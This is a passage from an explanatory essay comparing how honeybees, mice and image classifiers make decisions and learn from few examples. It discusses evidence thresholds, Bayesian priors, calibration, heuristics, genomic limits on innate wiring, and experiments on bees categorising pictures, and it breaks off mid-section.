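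In the easy test, bees accepted the correct colour faster than the wrong one, and the accuracy of acceptances fell as decision time increased (a rank correlation of −0.43). The accuracy of rejections hardly changed with time. This pattern doesn't fit a fixed evidence threshold, and MaBouDi and colleagues suggest that bees demand strong evidence for a quick landing and accept weaker evidence later, because inspecting a flower takes time and energy. Landing also exposes a bee to spiders and mantids, which would explain why rejection seems to be the default.

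However, differences between bees could produce some of the same pattern. If a poorly trained bee read cues correctly only 60% of the time and still waited for a lead of three, it would take 8.1 looks on average and be wrong 23% of the time. Mixing its decisions with those of better bees would make slow decisions look less accurate even if every bee had a fixed threshold. Bees that took longer to land for the first time in the easy test did perform worse. A convincing test of a falling threshold would therefore have to compare fast and slow decisions by the same bee.

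An earlier bumblebee experiment found the opposite, that slower choices were more accurate. MaBouDi and colleagues point out that that experiment measured flight time between flowers and didn't record rejections.

Their values for sensitivity and bias are hard to compare with those from other studies because they define the rates differently. Their "hit rate" is the share of landings that were correct, whereas H above is the share of good flowers that the bee landed on. Their "false positive rate" is the share of rejections that were wrong. Suppose a bee lands on 5 of 10 good flowers and 1 of 10 bad ones. The standard definitions give a d′ of 1.28 and a criterion of +0.64, which means the bee is reluctant to land. Their definitions give 1.33 and −0.30. The negative criterion they report in the easy test is therefore consistent with caution, although readers used to the standard definitions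 would think it meant the opposite.

MaBouDi and colleagues also looked for the simplest circuit that would behave like their bees. They started with two accumulators, one collecting evidence for accepting a flower and the other for rejecting it. Each drove a command cell, and the first command cell to reach a threshold determined the action. Both accumulators received the same sensory input, and this version chose at random. They then tested two additions separately. When each command cell inhibited the opposite accumulator, with stronger inhibition from the reject side, the model rejected more often but still couldn't tell the colours apart. When learning cells inhibited the two accumulators differently depending on a colour's reward history, the model could tell the colours apart, but correct landings and correct rejections were equally common. The model behaved like the bees only with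 both additions.

The model's learning cells would correspond to the output of the mushroom bodies, which support learning and memory in the bee's brain, and its accumulators to cells in the protocerebrum. This mapping is a hypothesis, and MaBouDi and colleagues say it still needs testing by recording from neurons or altering them. The model also takes the difference between high-reward and low-reward colours as given, so it mainly explains how a trained bee might choose rather than how it learned. The journal eLife assessed the evidence in *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* as solid, though one reviewer had doubts about the definition of rejection and the structure of the model.

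### Mice that learn where to expect a stimulus

Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, studied how mice make decisions when a visual cue is sometimes invisible. They used data from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups that had trained 139 mice on the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring it to the centre. The mouse received water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a delay for a wrong one. The contrast of the patch varied, and on about one trial in nine it was zero, which made the patch invisible. On those trials, the computer still assigned the patch to a side and rewarded the mouse for a correct turn.

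For the first 90 trials, the patch was equally likely to appear on either side. After that, it appeared on one side 80% of the time, and that side switched every 20 to 100 trials without any signal. When the patch was invisible, a mouse could therefore do better than chance only by working out from earlier trials which side was currently more likely. Knowing that side for certain would be as informative as a single cue that is right 80% of the time.

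The mice chose correctly on 58.7% of trials in which the patch was invisible. Their expectations shifted their choices most on these trials and hardly at all at full contrast. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern because strong evidence outweighs a modest prior, whereas a simple habit of turning one way would have had the same effect at every contrast. After a switch, the mice recovered with a time constant of about five trials, compared with 2.4 for the benchmark observer, which knew the structure of the task.

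This observer was right on 61.1% of invisible trials, only 2.4 percentage points more than the mice. It calculates the Bayes-optimal probability for each side and then chooses each side with that probability. This strategy, called probability matching, is less accurate than always choosing the likelier side. If the observer were certain which side the 80% favoured, it would be right 68% of the time by matching (0.8² + 0.2²) and 80% of the time by always choosing that side. The same arithmetic applied to the 61.1% figure suggests that the best possible score, from always choosing the likelier side, is somewhere between 68% and 74%, about 10 to 15 points above the mice.

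MaBouDi and colleagues think their bees were probably matching too when they chose between the 66% and 33% colours. They consider matching to be the best strategy when rewards are unknown and likely to change, since an animal that always picks the current favourite may not notice when another option improves. In the mouse task, though, the water or noise after each turn revealed the correct side whichever way the mouse had turned, so trying the less likely side gave no extra information.

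Findling and colleagues then looked for the prior in the brain by trying to predict the Bayes-optimal probability from neural activity recorded in 242 brain regions during the half second or so before each patch appeared. The prediction worked in 73 of them, or about 30%. With a stricter statistical test and added imaging data, the number was 58. These regions included areas involved in planning and movement, but also the primary visual cortex and the relay that carries signals to it from the eyes.

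Slow drift in the recordings could have produced such a result by chance, because the prior also changes slowly. Findling and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with invented sequences of trials, and counted only results that were better than most of the results from those sequences. Posture and eye position didn't fully explain the signal either. The predicted prior also tracked the mice's choices on trials where the stimulus was invisible, which suggests that the brain uses it.

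They argue that the prior influences processing throughout the brain, not only at a final decision stage. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, found something similar for incoming evidence. In mice that had learned to report changes in an ambiguous visual stimulus, small groups of neurons in most brain areas added up evidence over time. But in a sound task, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, found that the auditory cortex represented the sound regardless of which reward the mice expected. The prior in this task concerned reward size rather than stimulus location, so both findings about priors may be right.

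### Confidence and abstention in classifiers

Most image classifiers give a confidence for each category along with their answer. A classifier is calibrated if these numbers match how often it is right, so that it is correct on 90% of the pictures to which it assigns 90% confidence. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

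The toy classifier described earlier labelled a picture a cat because its features were closest to the cat average. A prototypical network turns squared distances into confidences by computing e^(−distance²/T) for each category and dividing by the total. With T = 1, the toy picture gets 39% for cat, 35% for pig and 26% for lamb. With T = 0.05, it gets 90% for cat and 10% for pig. Changing T therefore changes the confidence a lot without changing the answer. In a method called temperature scaling, developers choose the T that gives accurate confidences on labelled pictures held back from training. Six support pictures are far too few for this, so a few-shot classifier's confidences have to be calibrated mostly with earlier data.

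Good calibration lets a classifier abstain sensibly. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and passing the picture to a person carries a loss of 0.1. If the classifier is well calibrated, its expected loss from answering is one minus its confidence, so it should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. A classifier that reports 95% confidence on a group of pictures but is right on only 85% of them will answer at an expected loss of 0.15, when the loss from abstaining is only 0.1. Because a classifier can get a low error rate by answering only the easiest pictures, researchers report the error rate on answered pictures together with coverage, the share of pictures it answers.

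A bee that leaves a doubtful flower is doing something similar, but it can also hover and collect more evidence first. A classifier with fixed weights usually gives the same answer when it runs again on the same picture, so it would need new photographs, and the sequential test could then determine when to stop taking them. A comparison that makes a classifier answer after one picture, but lets a bee inspect and reject as many flowers as it likes, therefore measures different things in the two.

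### Optimal rules and cheap heuristics

When every cue is equally reliable, the sequential test amounts to keeping a tally and stopping when one option leads by three. A bee could do this without anything like logarithms or probabilities and still be exactly optimal. An experimenter could mix cues of different reliability to test whether a bee weighs cues or only counts them. A single cue that is right 95% of the time adds ln 19, enough to reach the 95% target, so a bee that weighed cues would stop there, while one that only counted them would wait for two more.

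The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people and animals often rely on simple rules of this kind, called heuristics, and that the rules work because they fit the environments where they are used. One example is take-the-best, which chooses between two options by comparing them on the most reliable cue and moving to the next cue only if there is a tie. With little data, it can even beat a more complex rule, because the complex rule depends on more estimates and those estimates are poor when data is limited.

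Critics object that this account doesn't explain how an animal gets the right heuristic or knows when to drop it, and that with enough heuristics to choose from, a researcher can find one to fit almost any behaviour after the fact. Another objection is that a calculation of the optimum can include the time and effort that thinking takes, in which case a heuristic that needs little computation may be the optimal rule for a small brain. This last objection is partly about what to call optimal, much like the dispute over Simon's bounded rationality. Settling the other two requires evidence about particular rules in particular tasks.

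The mouse study provides some. Findling and colleagues fitted several models to the mice's choices and found that most mice, in most sessions, seemed to use a running average of their own recent actions:

new estimate for "right" = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (1 if the last turn was to the right, 0 if it was to the left)

The mice's typical memory of 5.45 trials corresponds to an α of about 0.18. At that value, five consecutive turns to the right would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.82. This rule needs no knowledge of how the task switches sides, yet in simulations it scored only 1.9% below the Bayes-optimal version.

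The running-average rule also predicts a characteristic mistake. After a wrong turn to the right, the noise signals that the patch was on the left, so a Bayesian observer would raise its estimate for the left. The running average instead raises the estimate for the right, because the mouse turned that way. As the rule predicts, mice did worse on invisible trials after an error than after a correct turn, and the prior that Findling and colleagues read from the brain showed the same pattern. The mice also updated their expectations during the first 90 trials, when neither side was favoured.

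These results favour a heuristic over the full Bayesian calculation, at least in this task. They also support Gigerenzer's claim about fit, because the mice's typical memory length was close to the best one for this rule. The mice may have adjusted this length during training, or they may already have had a habit that happened to suit the task, so the results don't answer the critics' question of where the right heuristic comes from.

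The fit also depends on the environment. The heuristic works because the patch is usually visible, so a mouse's past turns mostly match the correct sides. If the patch were invisible in most trials, the running average would consist largely of the mouse's own guesses, while a Bayesian observer could still learn from the water and the noise. Honeybees face a similar problem when they keep to one kind of flower. *Honey Bee Foraging Decisions Are Shaped by Floral Trait Distinctiveness* (Hernández, García and colleagues, 2025) describes this as optimal while that flower is the best available, but less valuable as the supply changes. In the experiment, the bees' accuracy depended on how different the flowers looked and on whether nectar was increasing or decreasing.

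## What evolution, motivation and the senses do to a comparison

The cautious bee in the previous section chose correctly 74% of the time and the bolder one 84%, although both could tell good flowers from bad equally well. A raw score can therefore understate an ability, and it can also overstate one. For this reason, cognitive scientists separate competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does in a test). The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language, because native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" even though they know the past tense is "swam". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the distinction to machines too.

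Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect a fall, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists found that infants looked longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Removing a physical obstacle can also confirm a difference between species. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that humans and chimpanzees differ in their capacity for language.

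### Motivation and attention

Firestone notes that experiments on reward use water, alcohol or cocaine for rodents, stickers or soft toys for children, and money or course credit for adults. Paying all of them in dollars would make the conditions identical, but the comparison would be meaningless because researchers need to match how much each animal wants its reward. That is hard to check. A rat that has just drunk its fill may ignore a picture it recognises. Algorithms don't have this problem, and *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that they don't tire over many trials either.

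Experimenters can correct roughly for inattention by including trials so easy that an attentive animal should always be right. Suppose an animal choosing between two pictures guesses on a share m of trials because its attention has wandered, and is right with probability q on the rest. Its score is then (1 − m)q + m/2. If it scores 80% on the easy trials, where q should be 1, m must be 40%. If it scores 68% on the hard trials, q is 80%. A classifier that scored 75% on the hard pictures would therefore outscore the animal, even though the animal recognises them better when it is paying attention. The correction assumes that attention wanders equally often on easy and hard trials, which would be wrong if animals give up on the hard ones.

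### Different eyes and different answers

Human eyes see sharply and in full colour only near the centre of gaze, whereas a digital picture can be equally detailed everywhere. A honeybee's eye has about 4,500 facets, according to *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm for an Aerial Agent Using Satellite Imagery*, which gives it roughly the detail of a 67-by-67-pixel picture spread over its whole field of view. If the facets were evenly spaced, a picture that filled a tenth of that field would cover about 450 of them, fewer than half of the 1,024 pixels that guicost's classifier received. The bee can see more detail by flying closer. Bees also see ultraviolet light, which ordinary photographs leave out, so a picture of a flower may lack markings that a bee would see on the real one.

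Such differences in input can look like differences in how two systems think. Adversarial examples are pictures that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Some researchers concluded from these errors that machines process pictures in a way alien to us, but some of the apparent difference in processing came from the eye. Firestone describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and then looked for alterations that still fooled them. The alterations that made these classifiers call a cat a dog also made the cat look doglike to people, who called it a dog when they saw it only briefly.

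A comparison also depends on which answers the subject is allowed to give. Many classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, so one may call a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance. A bee choosing between two pictures in a maze is also restricted, because it can't report that neither resembles the sample.

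Training can also hide an ability. Many networks call a picture of a cat with elephant skin an elephant, which suggested they couldn't classify by shape. But when Geirhos and colleagues altered the training pictures so that texture no longer indicated the category, the networks used shape.

Firestone also gives an example of a difference that remained after such checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a relation that honeybees can learn in matching tasks. All nine scored at or near chance, and neither poor eyesight, restricted labels nor a mismatched task seemed to explain it. These networks were feedforward, meaning they had no connections from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Their failure is only weak evidence that the task requires such feedback, because other feedforward networks, or the same ones trained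 differently, might succeed. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback might not be necessary, at least in the visual reasoning tasks they studied.

### High scores without the ability

In the 1970s, American arcades let customers play tic-tac-toe against a chicken that seldom lost. Halina explains in *Kinds of Intelligence* that the chicken pecked a switch when a light flashed, and a computer program chose the move. The chicken always went first, so a customer could at best tie. One casino operator suggested a prize of $100,000 for anyone who won. Even B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who had trained the couple whose company first produced the games, played a chicken several times and lost.

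To expose the trick, an investigator would have had to disconnect the program or notice that the bird pecked the same switch whatever was on the board. Counting wins or trying new board positions would not have worked, because the program could handle new positions too. Halina recommends looking for signatures of an ability rather than for success. One possible signature is a pattern of errors that only a particular way of solving the task would produce.

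Easy test materials can make animals seem more capable than they are. *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors* argues that bees may need only very simple circuits for the black-and-white bar patterns common in honeybee experiments. Success with those patterns is therefore weak evidence about how bees would do with photographs. Machines can also get undeserved credit. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that tests designed for people can rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems, which may memorise answers, retrieve near-matches or exploit shortcuts.

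### How many examples is one toy?

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, thinks that critics hold machines to a standard that humans and animals don't meet either. He uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of the human mind. This has distorted research on apes. For example, experimenters compared children tested on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees tested behind Plexiglas with strangers.

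Buckner disputes the complaint that neural networks need too much data. ImageNet, a standard training collection, contains 14 million labelled pictures, while a child seems to learn about a new toy from one encounter. But people take in about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with the toy provide 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the brain may replay these many times during sleep. Buckner concludes that the encounter could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples. *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm* assumes that bees take in 60 images a second and calculates a lifetime total of 311 million, about 22 times the number in ImageNet. This total includes nights and time in the dark hive, so the real number must be much lower.

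Counting each view as a separate example overstates how much data the child gets. Successive views of one toy are nearly identical, so 7,000 of them contain much less information than photographs of 7,000 different toys, and most of the views are unlabeled. Buckner's calculation shows that the child gets more than one example, but it doesn't show that the child and the network need equal amounts of data.

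Buckner's argument about one-shot learning is stronger. Adults can recognise and draw a new handwritten character after seeing it once, but only after years of practice with other characters. Critics discount a network's one-shot success because of its pretraining, so they should discount the adult's too. Buckner argues that nobody can fairly hold the difference between people and networks against the networks until researchers know how much practice and inherited structure people need. For the same reason, nobody can yet say that the difference would disappear if that practice and structure were counted.

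### What fits in a genome

Researchers could in principle record an animal's practice, but not its ancestors' experience. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate rather than the result of clever learning. In his account, animals start life with highly structured brain wiring that produces much of their behaviour directly and lets them learn the rest quickly. Spiders are ready to hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups fostered by mothers of another species still grow up to dig like their biological parents.

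Whatever an animal inherits in this way must pass through its genome, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. DNA has four letters, so each base pair stores at most 2 bits. A complete wiring list would have to include the target of every synapse, which takes log₂N bits per synapse in a brain with N neurons.

*The black honey bee genome* reports an assembly of 227 million base pairs, slightly longer than the reference genome. That is 454 million bits, or about 57 megabytes. With a million neurons, each target takes 20 bits, so a billion synapses would need 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. The same calculation for the roundworm *C. elegans* and for humans gives very different results:

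| | Neurons | Synapses | Wiring list | Genome capacity | List size relative to genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 7,000 | 8 kilobytes | 25 megabytes | 0.0003 times |
| Honeybee | 1 million | 1 billion | 2.5 gigabytes | 57 megabytes | 44 times |
| Human | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 460,000 gigabytes | 0.75 gigabytes | 600,000 times |

The weakest number for the honeybee is the billion synapses, which *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm* mentions without showing a count. The fruit fly offers a check, since Dorkenwald and colleagues' counts give about 390 synapses per neuron. At that rate, a worker bee's 810,000 neurons would have about 317 million synapses, and the wiring list would still be 14 times too long for the genome. A more efficient code could shorten the list, for example by ignoring the order of each neuron's targets or naming a pair of neurons only once when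 several synapses connect them. But the genome also has to describe the rest of the bee, so it can store rules for wiring the brain but almost certainly not the list itself. The margin is far smaller than in humans.

A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, though such a grid wouldn't do much. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability a compact set of rules can produce. They used a network with 636,010 adjustable numbers that recognises handwritten digits, and a second network with only 1,973 that served as its genome. The small network calculated the strength of the connection between any two units in the large one from their labels, so it could generate the whole large network. They trained the two in alternation. The large network then got 94% of new digits right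 before any further training, compared with 10% from a random start and 98% after ordinary training.

This 322-fold compression is much more than the 44-fold that a bee would need, though recognising digits is an easy task and the number of weights isn't the same as the number of bits. The result also weakens Buckner's argument that the genome has room only for very general wiring principles, not for detailed knowledge of how people form characters. The small network passed on a quite specific ability to read digits. But its trained weights fed back into the artificial genome, an advantage that real evolution lacks because what an animal learns doesn't rewrite its DNA in this way.

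### Evolution as pretraining or as design

Zador describes two nested loops that extract regularities from the world, evolution across generations and learning within a lifetime. Training a network has to do the work of both, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". On this reading, evolution corresponds to pretraining. A bee starts an experiment already shaped by evolution, and its few trials correspond to the labelled pictures in a few-shot task.

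This parallel has limits. Developers usually pass on most or all of a pretrained network's weights, whereas a bee inherits at most 57 megabytes of information to build its whole body. Natural selection also gets little information from each life, essentially how many offspring the animal left. Counting everything a bee's ancestors saw as training data would therefore greatly overstate how much information reached the bee.

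The other reading compares evolution to an engineer designing a network. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors across the whole picture, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize an edge separately in each corner. Its designers took this idea partly from the visual cortex, and nobody counts it as training data. If evolution supplied only structure of this kind, the bee's data would include only what it gathered in its own lifetime. But engineers often choose a design by testing many alternatives on standard datasets, so the design depends on data too, though few people count it.

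| | Evolution as pretraining | Evolution as design |
|---|---|---|
| What the animal inherits | Knowledge of particular things | Rules for wiring and learning |
| Data to count for the animal | Its own life, plus an unknown amount from its ancestors | Its own life |
| Fair opponent | A pretrained network | A well-designed network with random weights |
| "Animals learn from less data" | Unproven, because nobody can count the total | Testable, and plausible where an animal needs few trials |

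Animals seem to inherit both specific behaviours and tendencies to learn. Deer mice inherit a particular style of burrow, while young rats inherit a tendency to form maps of places but have to learn each map. In Shuvaev and colleagues' tests with colour photographs, compressed networks started with scores of up to 76% instead of 10%, but after that they learned no faster than a random network that had reached the same level. A high early score can therefore come from a head start rather than faster learning, and a learning curve shows the difference better than a single score.

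How much inherited knowledge helps also depends on the task. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network to recognise everyday objects, then passed on its last two layers to a new network. The new network learned to recognise house numbers more slowly than it did from scratch. The early layers, which detect more general features, transferred well. Inherited knowledge could likewise slow a bee's learning when the pictures are unlike anything its ancestors saw. The claim that animals learn from less data is safest when limited to examples seen after the task began.

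### What a fair test controls

The machine's pictures should contain no more detail or colour than the animal can see from where it makes its choice. Researchers can blur them to match the animal's eyesight at that distance. Even identical pictures can make a comparison unfair. In one experiment that Firestone describes, human accuracy collapsed when photographs shrank below a critical patch size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. But those patches had been selected by testing people, and when researchers selected patches by testing networks instead, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply.

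Experience is easiest to match when researchers control everything an animal sees from birth, as in the work on newborn chicks discussed later. Otherwise, they can test the same network design with pretrained weights and with random ones. If an animal needs fewer examples than both versions, the result holds under either interpretation of evolution, but if it outperforms only the untrained version, the result depends on which interpretation is right.

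Test items should be new to both learners. For a pretrained network, this means checking the pretraining pictures for copies and near-copies of the test items. For an animal, it means using pictures that can't be sorted by orientation or another simple cue.

The animal's score should come from animals that did the task with the same options and scoring as the machine. Some comparisons between rodents and artificial agents instead use a constructed baseline, which mostly reflects the assumptions used to build it. Researchers should report the number of animals tested and the spread of their scores, because the average of a few well-trained bees may not represent the species well. They should also report how many animals they excluded for failing to learn the task. If 12 of 20 bees reach the training criterion and average 85% in the test, while the other eight would have scored 50%, the average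 for all 20 would be 71%.

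## Recognising pictures from few examples: honeybees, pigeons and image classifiers

The bees' score in guicost's comparison with classifiers came from an experiment that researchers at the Australian National University in Canberra published in 2004. Most earlier work on bees had used bars, gratings and other simple shapes. The Canberra team wanted to know whether bees could group colour pictures of natural things, and chose four categories: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. They arranged four pictures from each category into four sets, with one picture per category in each set, and trained the bees on the first set only.

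### Matching pictures in a three-chamber maze

In the first chamber, a bee saw a sample picture on the back wall and flew through a hole in it. From the second chamber, she could see through a transparent film to four more pictures on the back wall of the third. Each had a tube in the middle, but only the tube in the correct picture led to sugar solution. The picture whose tube she landed on first counted as her choice.

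During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample, so the bees were learning to match pictures and were not rewarded for sorting them by category. The researchers changed the sample and shuffled the four options every ten minutes, so each bee made about two visits between changes. Testing began on the third day of training, when the average bee had made about 80 rewarded visits. The bees then chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

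The team ran two kinds of transfer test. For exact matching, they took the sample and all four options from a set not used in training, and one option was still identical to the sample. The bees scored 62% with one such set and 61% with another. For category matching, they took the sample from the training set and the options from a different set. No option was identical to the sample, so the bee had to find the picture of the same kind. Guicost puts the accuracy on this test at about 60%. Two bees for which the team gave separate figures scored 76% and 85% with the fourth set, which the bees saw only in category matching, compared with 58% and 67% on the training set. Category matching was apparently no harder for these two than exact matching.

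A bee could score 62.5% without looking at the sample. If she guessed on her first visit after a change, eventually found the sugar, and returned to the same place on her second visit, she would be right 25% of the time on first visits and always right on second ones. But she would also return to the old place after the next change. The researchers found that, right after a change, bees went to the previously rewarded position on 8% to 37% of visits, depending on the test, and never significantly more often than chance. The bees weren't smelling the sugar either, since they chose at random when the sample and all four options were the same picture.

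So the bees were using the pictures, but it isn't clear which features they used. Every landscape had blue sky above a darker band of bush, and every plant picture had a green stem, so a few simple features might have been enough. Colour wasn't essential, because bees could match a colour picture to a grey copy of it. Brightness alone wouldn't have worked, since the flowers and stems were about equally bright. The researchers suspected that the bees combined cues, such as the symmetry of a round flower and the line of the horizon.

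Benard, Stach and Giurfa (2006), in *Categorization of visual stimuli in the honeybee Apis mellifera*, reviewed this experiment and several like it. They use an old definition of categorisation as generalisation within classes and discrimination between them. A bee that can't tell two landscapes apart isn't generalising when it treats them alike, and in most of these experiments nobody had fully ruled this out. The Canberra team did test four pairs of pictures from the same category, choosing pairs that looked hard to tell apart. Trained bees chose correctly 63% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test covered only 4 of the 24 possible pairs, but it makes it unlikely that the bees grouped pictures simply because they couldn't tell them apart.

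### How much of each picture the bee saw

Guicost estimated that a honeybee's eye has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels. Using a diagram of the maze, Guicost also estimated that each picture covered about a fifth of those pixels in each direction, so the bee would have seen it at roughly 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 in all. At the lower resolution given earlier, 67 by 67 pixels for the whole eye, the bee would have seen each picture at about 13 by 13.

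Shrinking a landscape photograph to 20 by 20 pixels leaves little more than a few coloured blocks. Guicost thinks this is why bees did so poorly at exact matching, which should be an easy task, and that the 60% result is therefore a poor measure of how well they learn. But the 20-by-20 estimate depends on the bee choosing from the second chamber, and bees in other experiments inspect pictures from close up.

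### How many shots is "one-shot"?

This task has the format of a four-way one-shot task. The four options are the support set, with one picture per category, and the sample is the new picture to classify. But the bees had seen these pictures much more than once. They made 80 rewarded visits to a training set of four pictures, or about 20 per picture. Two of the three other sets appeared in both kinds of test. In exact matching alone, bees made an average of 57 visits with one of these sets and 32 with the other, and could find sugar every time.

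Only the fourth set was new in the category tests, and even there ten bees made 281 visits, about 28 each. The researchers kept each test to ten minutes and separated tests by at least 40 minutes of ordinary training to limit what the bees could learn from them. This makes learning within a single test unlikely, but by her last test with the fourth set, a bee had already found sugar behind its pictures many times. Scores from first visits alone would be better evidence of one-shot categorising.

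Guicost guesses that repetition, such as the bees' 80 visits, mostly teaches them what the task is and does little to teach them the categories. But an experiment by Stach and Giurfa that Benard and colleagues describe suggests that seeing the same two pictures more often can also make bees generalise more. Bees trained on one pair of complex patterns, then chose between simplified versions that kept only the basic layout. After 21 visits, they couldn't tell the simplified versions apart, and they preferred the original pattern to its simplification. After 42 visits, they chose the right simplified version and treated it as equal to the original. By contrast, a network that keeps training on two pictures often fits those two more closely and gets worse on others.

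The average may also be too high because bees dropped out during the experiment. Of about 20 bees marked at the start, 19 took part in the first tests, 10 took part in the category tests, and 8 remained when the experiment ended after 11 days. If the bees that stopped coming were the worst at the task, a typical forager would score below 60%.

### Symmetry, faces and paintings

Bees did better when the categories followed a single rule. Giurfa, Eichmann and Menzel (1996), in *Symmetry perception in an insect*, trained bees to tell symmetric patterns from asymmetric ones. Each training trial offered three patterns, one of which earned sugar, and the patterns kept changing so that the bees couldn't memorise one. At intervals the bees chose without reward among 12 new patterns, half of them symmetric. They did badly in the first six tests, then improved abruptly from the seventh. Guicost gives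 their eventual accuracy as about 85%.

Bees trained to choose symmetric patterns came closer to new symmetric patterns, and hovered longer in front of them, than bees trained to choose asymmetric patterns did with new asymmetric ones. Benard and colleagues suggest that the bees were born ready to learn about symmetry, or had already experienced it in flowers, which are mostly symmetric. In either case the bees had relevant prior knowledge, so it is difficult to treat the training patterns as the only examples they had.

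Such knowledge is less likely to help bees recognise human faces. In 2005 a group working in Mainz trained bees to land on a black-and-white photograph of one face for sugar and to avoid another, which came with bitter quinine. The bees first made more than 50 visits to learn to tell the target face from a crude drawing of a face. When a photograph of a similar face replaced the drawing, they performed near chance and took about 100 more choices to pass 80% correct. They then picked the target over faces they had never seen, but did much worse when the researchers turned both faces upside down. Two of the bees came back two days later and scored 79% and 76%, down from 94% and 87%.

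These scores come from five bees, after two others failed the preliminary training and lost interest. As guicost points out, the researchers never showed the bees a different photograph of the same person. All the new faces were wrong answers, so a bee that had memorised one picture could reject them. In later experiments, bees coped badly with unfamiliar views at first, but could learn to recognise a new view that lay between views they already knew. *Configural processing enables discrimination and categorization of face-like stimuli in honeybees* suggests that bees may recognise the arrangement of features in a face in the same way they tell flowers apart.

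The evidence on artistic style is weaker. *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2012), by Wen Wu and colleagues, reports that bees can tell the two painters' works apart. The University of Queensland (2012), where the work took place, says the bees learned five pairs of paintings at once. The blog NeuroDojo (2012) notes that the bees' performance usually fell to near chance on new paintings by the same artists, and stayed at its earlier level in only a few cases. So the bees could mostly have been remembering particular paintings. Wu and colleagues think bees might learn the styles with more time, but honeybees don't live long enough for very long training.

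### Which regularities bees pick up

In all these experiments, sugar rewards indicated what the bees should learn. In a 2020 comparison described in *Structuring the World*, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues instead studied what bees, human adults and infants learn from scenes without such guidance. They showed all three groups the same displays of several shapes, some of which tended to appear together.

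Suppose shapes A and B appear side by side in 20 of 100 displays, and neither appears without the other. Shapes C and D also appear side by side in 20 displays, but each appears in another 20 without its partner. The two pairs are equally frequent, but their conditional probabilities differ, because B appears in every display that contains A, while D appears in only half of those that contain C. A learner that records only how often pairs occur would treat the two pairs alike.

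The bees first learned how often single shapes occurred and then how often pairs did, but showed no sign of learning conditional probabilities. Human adults and infants learned the most reliable groups of shapes first. Adults, unlike infants, also remained sensitive to how often single shapes appeared. The bees nevertheless generalised to new situations as successfully as people did, so equal scores on a transfer test can come from learning different things. In surroundings full of common but meaningless coincidences, a bee would be more likely than a person to treat a frequent pair as a real object.

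### How a small brain could do it

MaBouDi and colleagues (2025), in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, built a simulated bee to find out how few neurons might be enough for pattern recognition. Its eye has 5,625 light detectors in a 75-by-75 grid. These feed 625 cells in the first processing layer, which feed 250 in the second and 50 in the third, the lobula. The lobula cells connect at random to a layer representing the mushroom bodies, the bee's learning centre, and this layer drives a single output neuron. The simulated bee accepts a pattern when the output neuron fires less than usual and rejects it when the neuron fires more.

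The simulated bee flies past a pattern from left to right and gets five overlapping views of it. Signals from the earlier views reach a lobula cell after longer delays, so all five arrive together. The cell then responds to an edge at a particular angle that moves across the eye at a particular speed. This reduces 28,125 brightness values (five views of 5,625) to 50 firing rates.

Nobody programmed these edge detectors. MaBouDi and colleagues showed the model 50,000 short scans of 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes, without any reward. Connections from the first layer changed according to Oja's rule:

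change in w = γ × y × (x − y × w)

Here w is the strength of a connection, x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell and γ sets the speed of learning. The connection grows when both cells are active together, and the last term keeps it from growing without limit. Lobula cells that were often active together began to inhibit each other more strongly, so they came to respond to different things.

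The result is a sparse code, in which only a few cells respond to any one picture. MaBouDi and colleagues measured this with an index equal to the square of the average firing rate divided by the average of the squared rates. For 50 cells, the index is 1 if all fire equally, 0.1 if five fire equally and the rest are silent, and 0.02 if only one fires. Training on natural pictures lowered the index significantly. Training on scrambled pictures with the same pixels had little or no effect, so the cells were adapting to the structure of natural scenes.

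Rewarded learning changes only the connections to the output neuron, much as a few-shot classifier uses its labelled examples only to build the final rule.

The team trained 20 simulated bees to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, with 100 exposures to each. Accuracy depended heavily on how they scanned:

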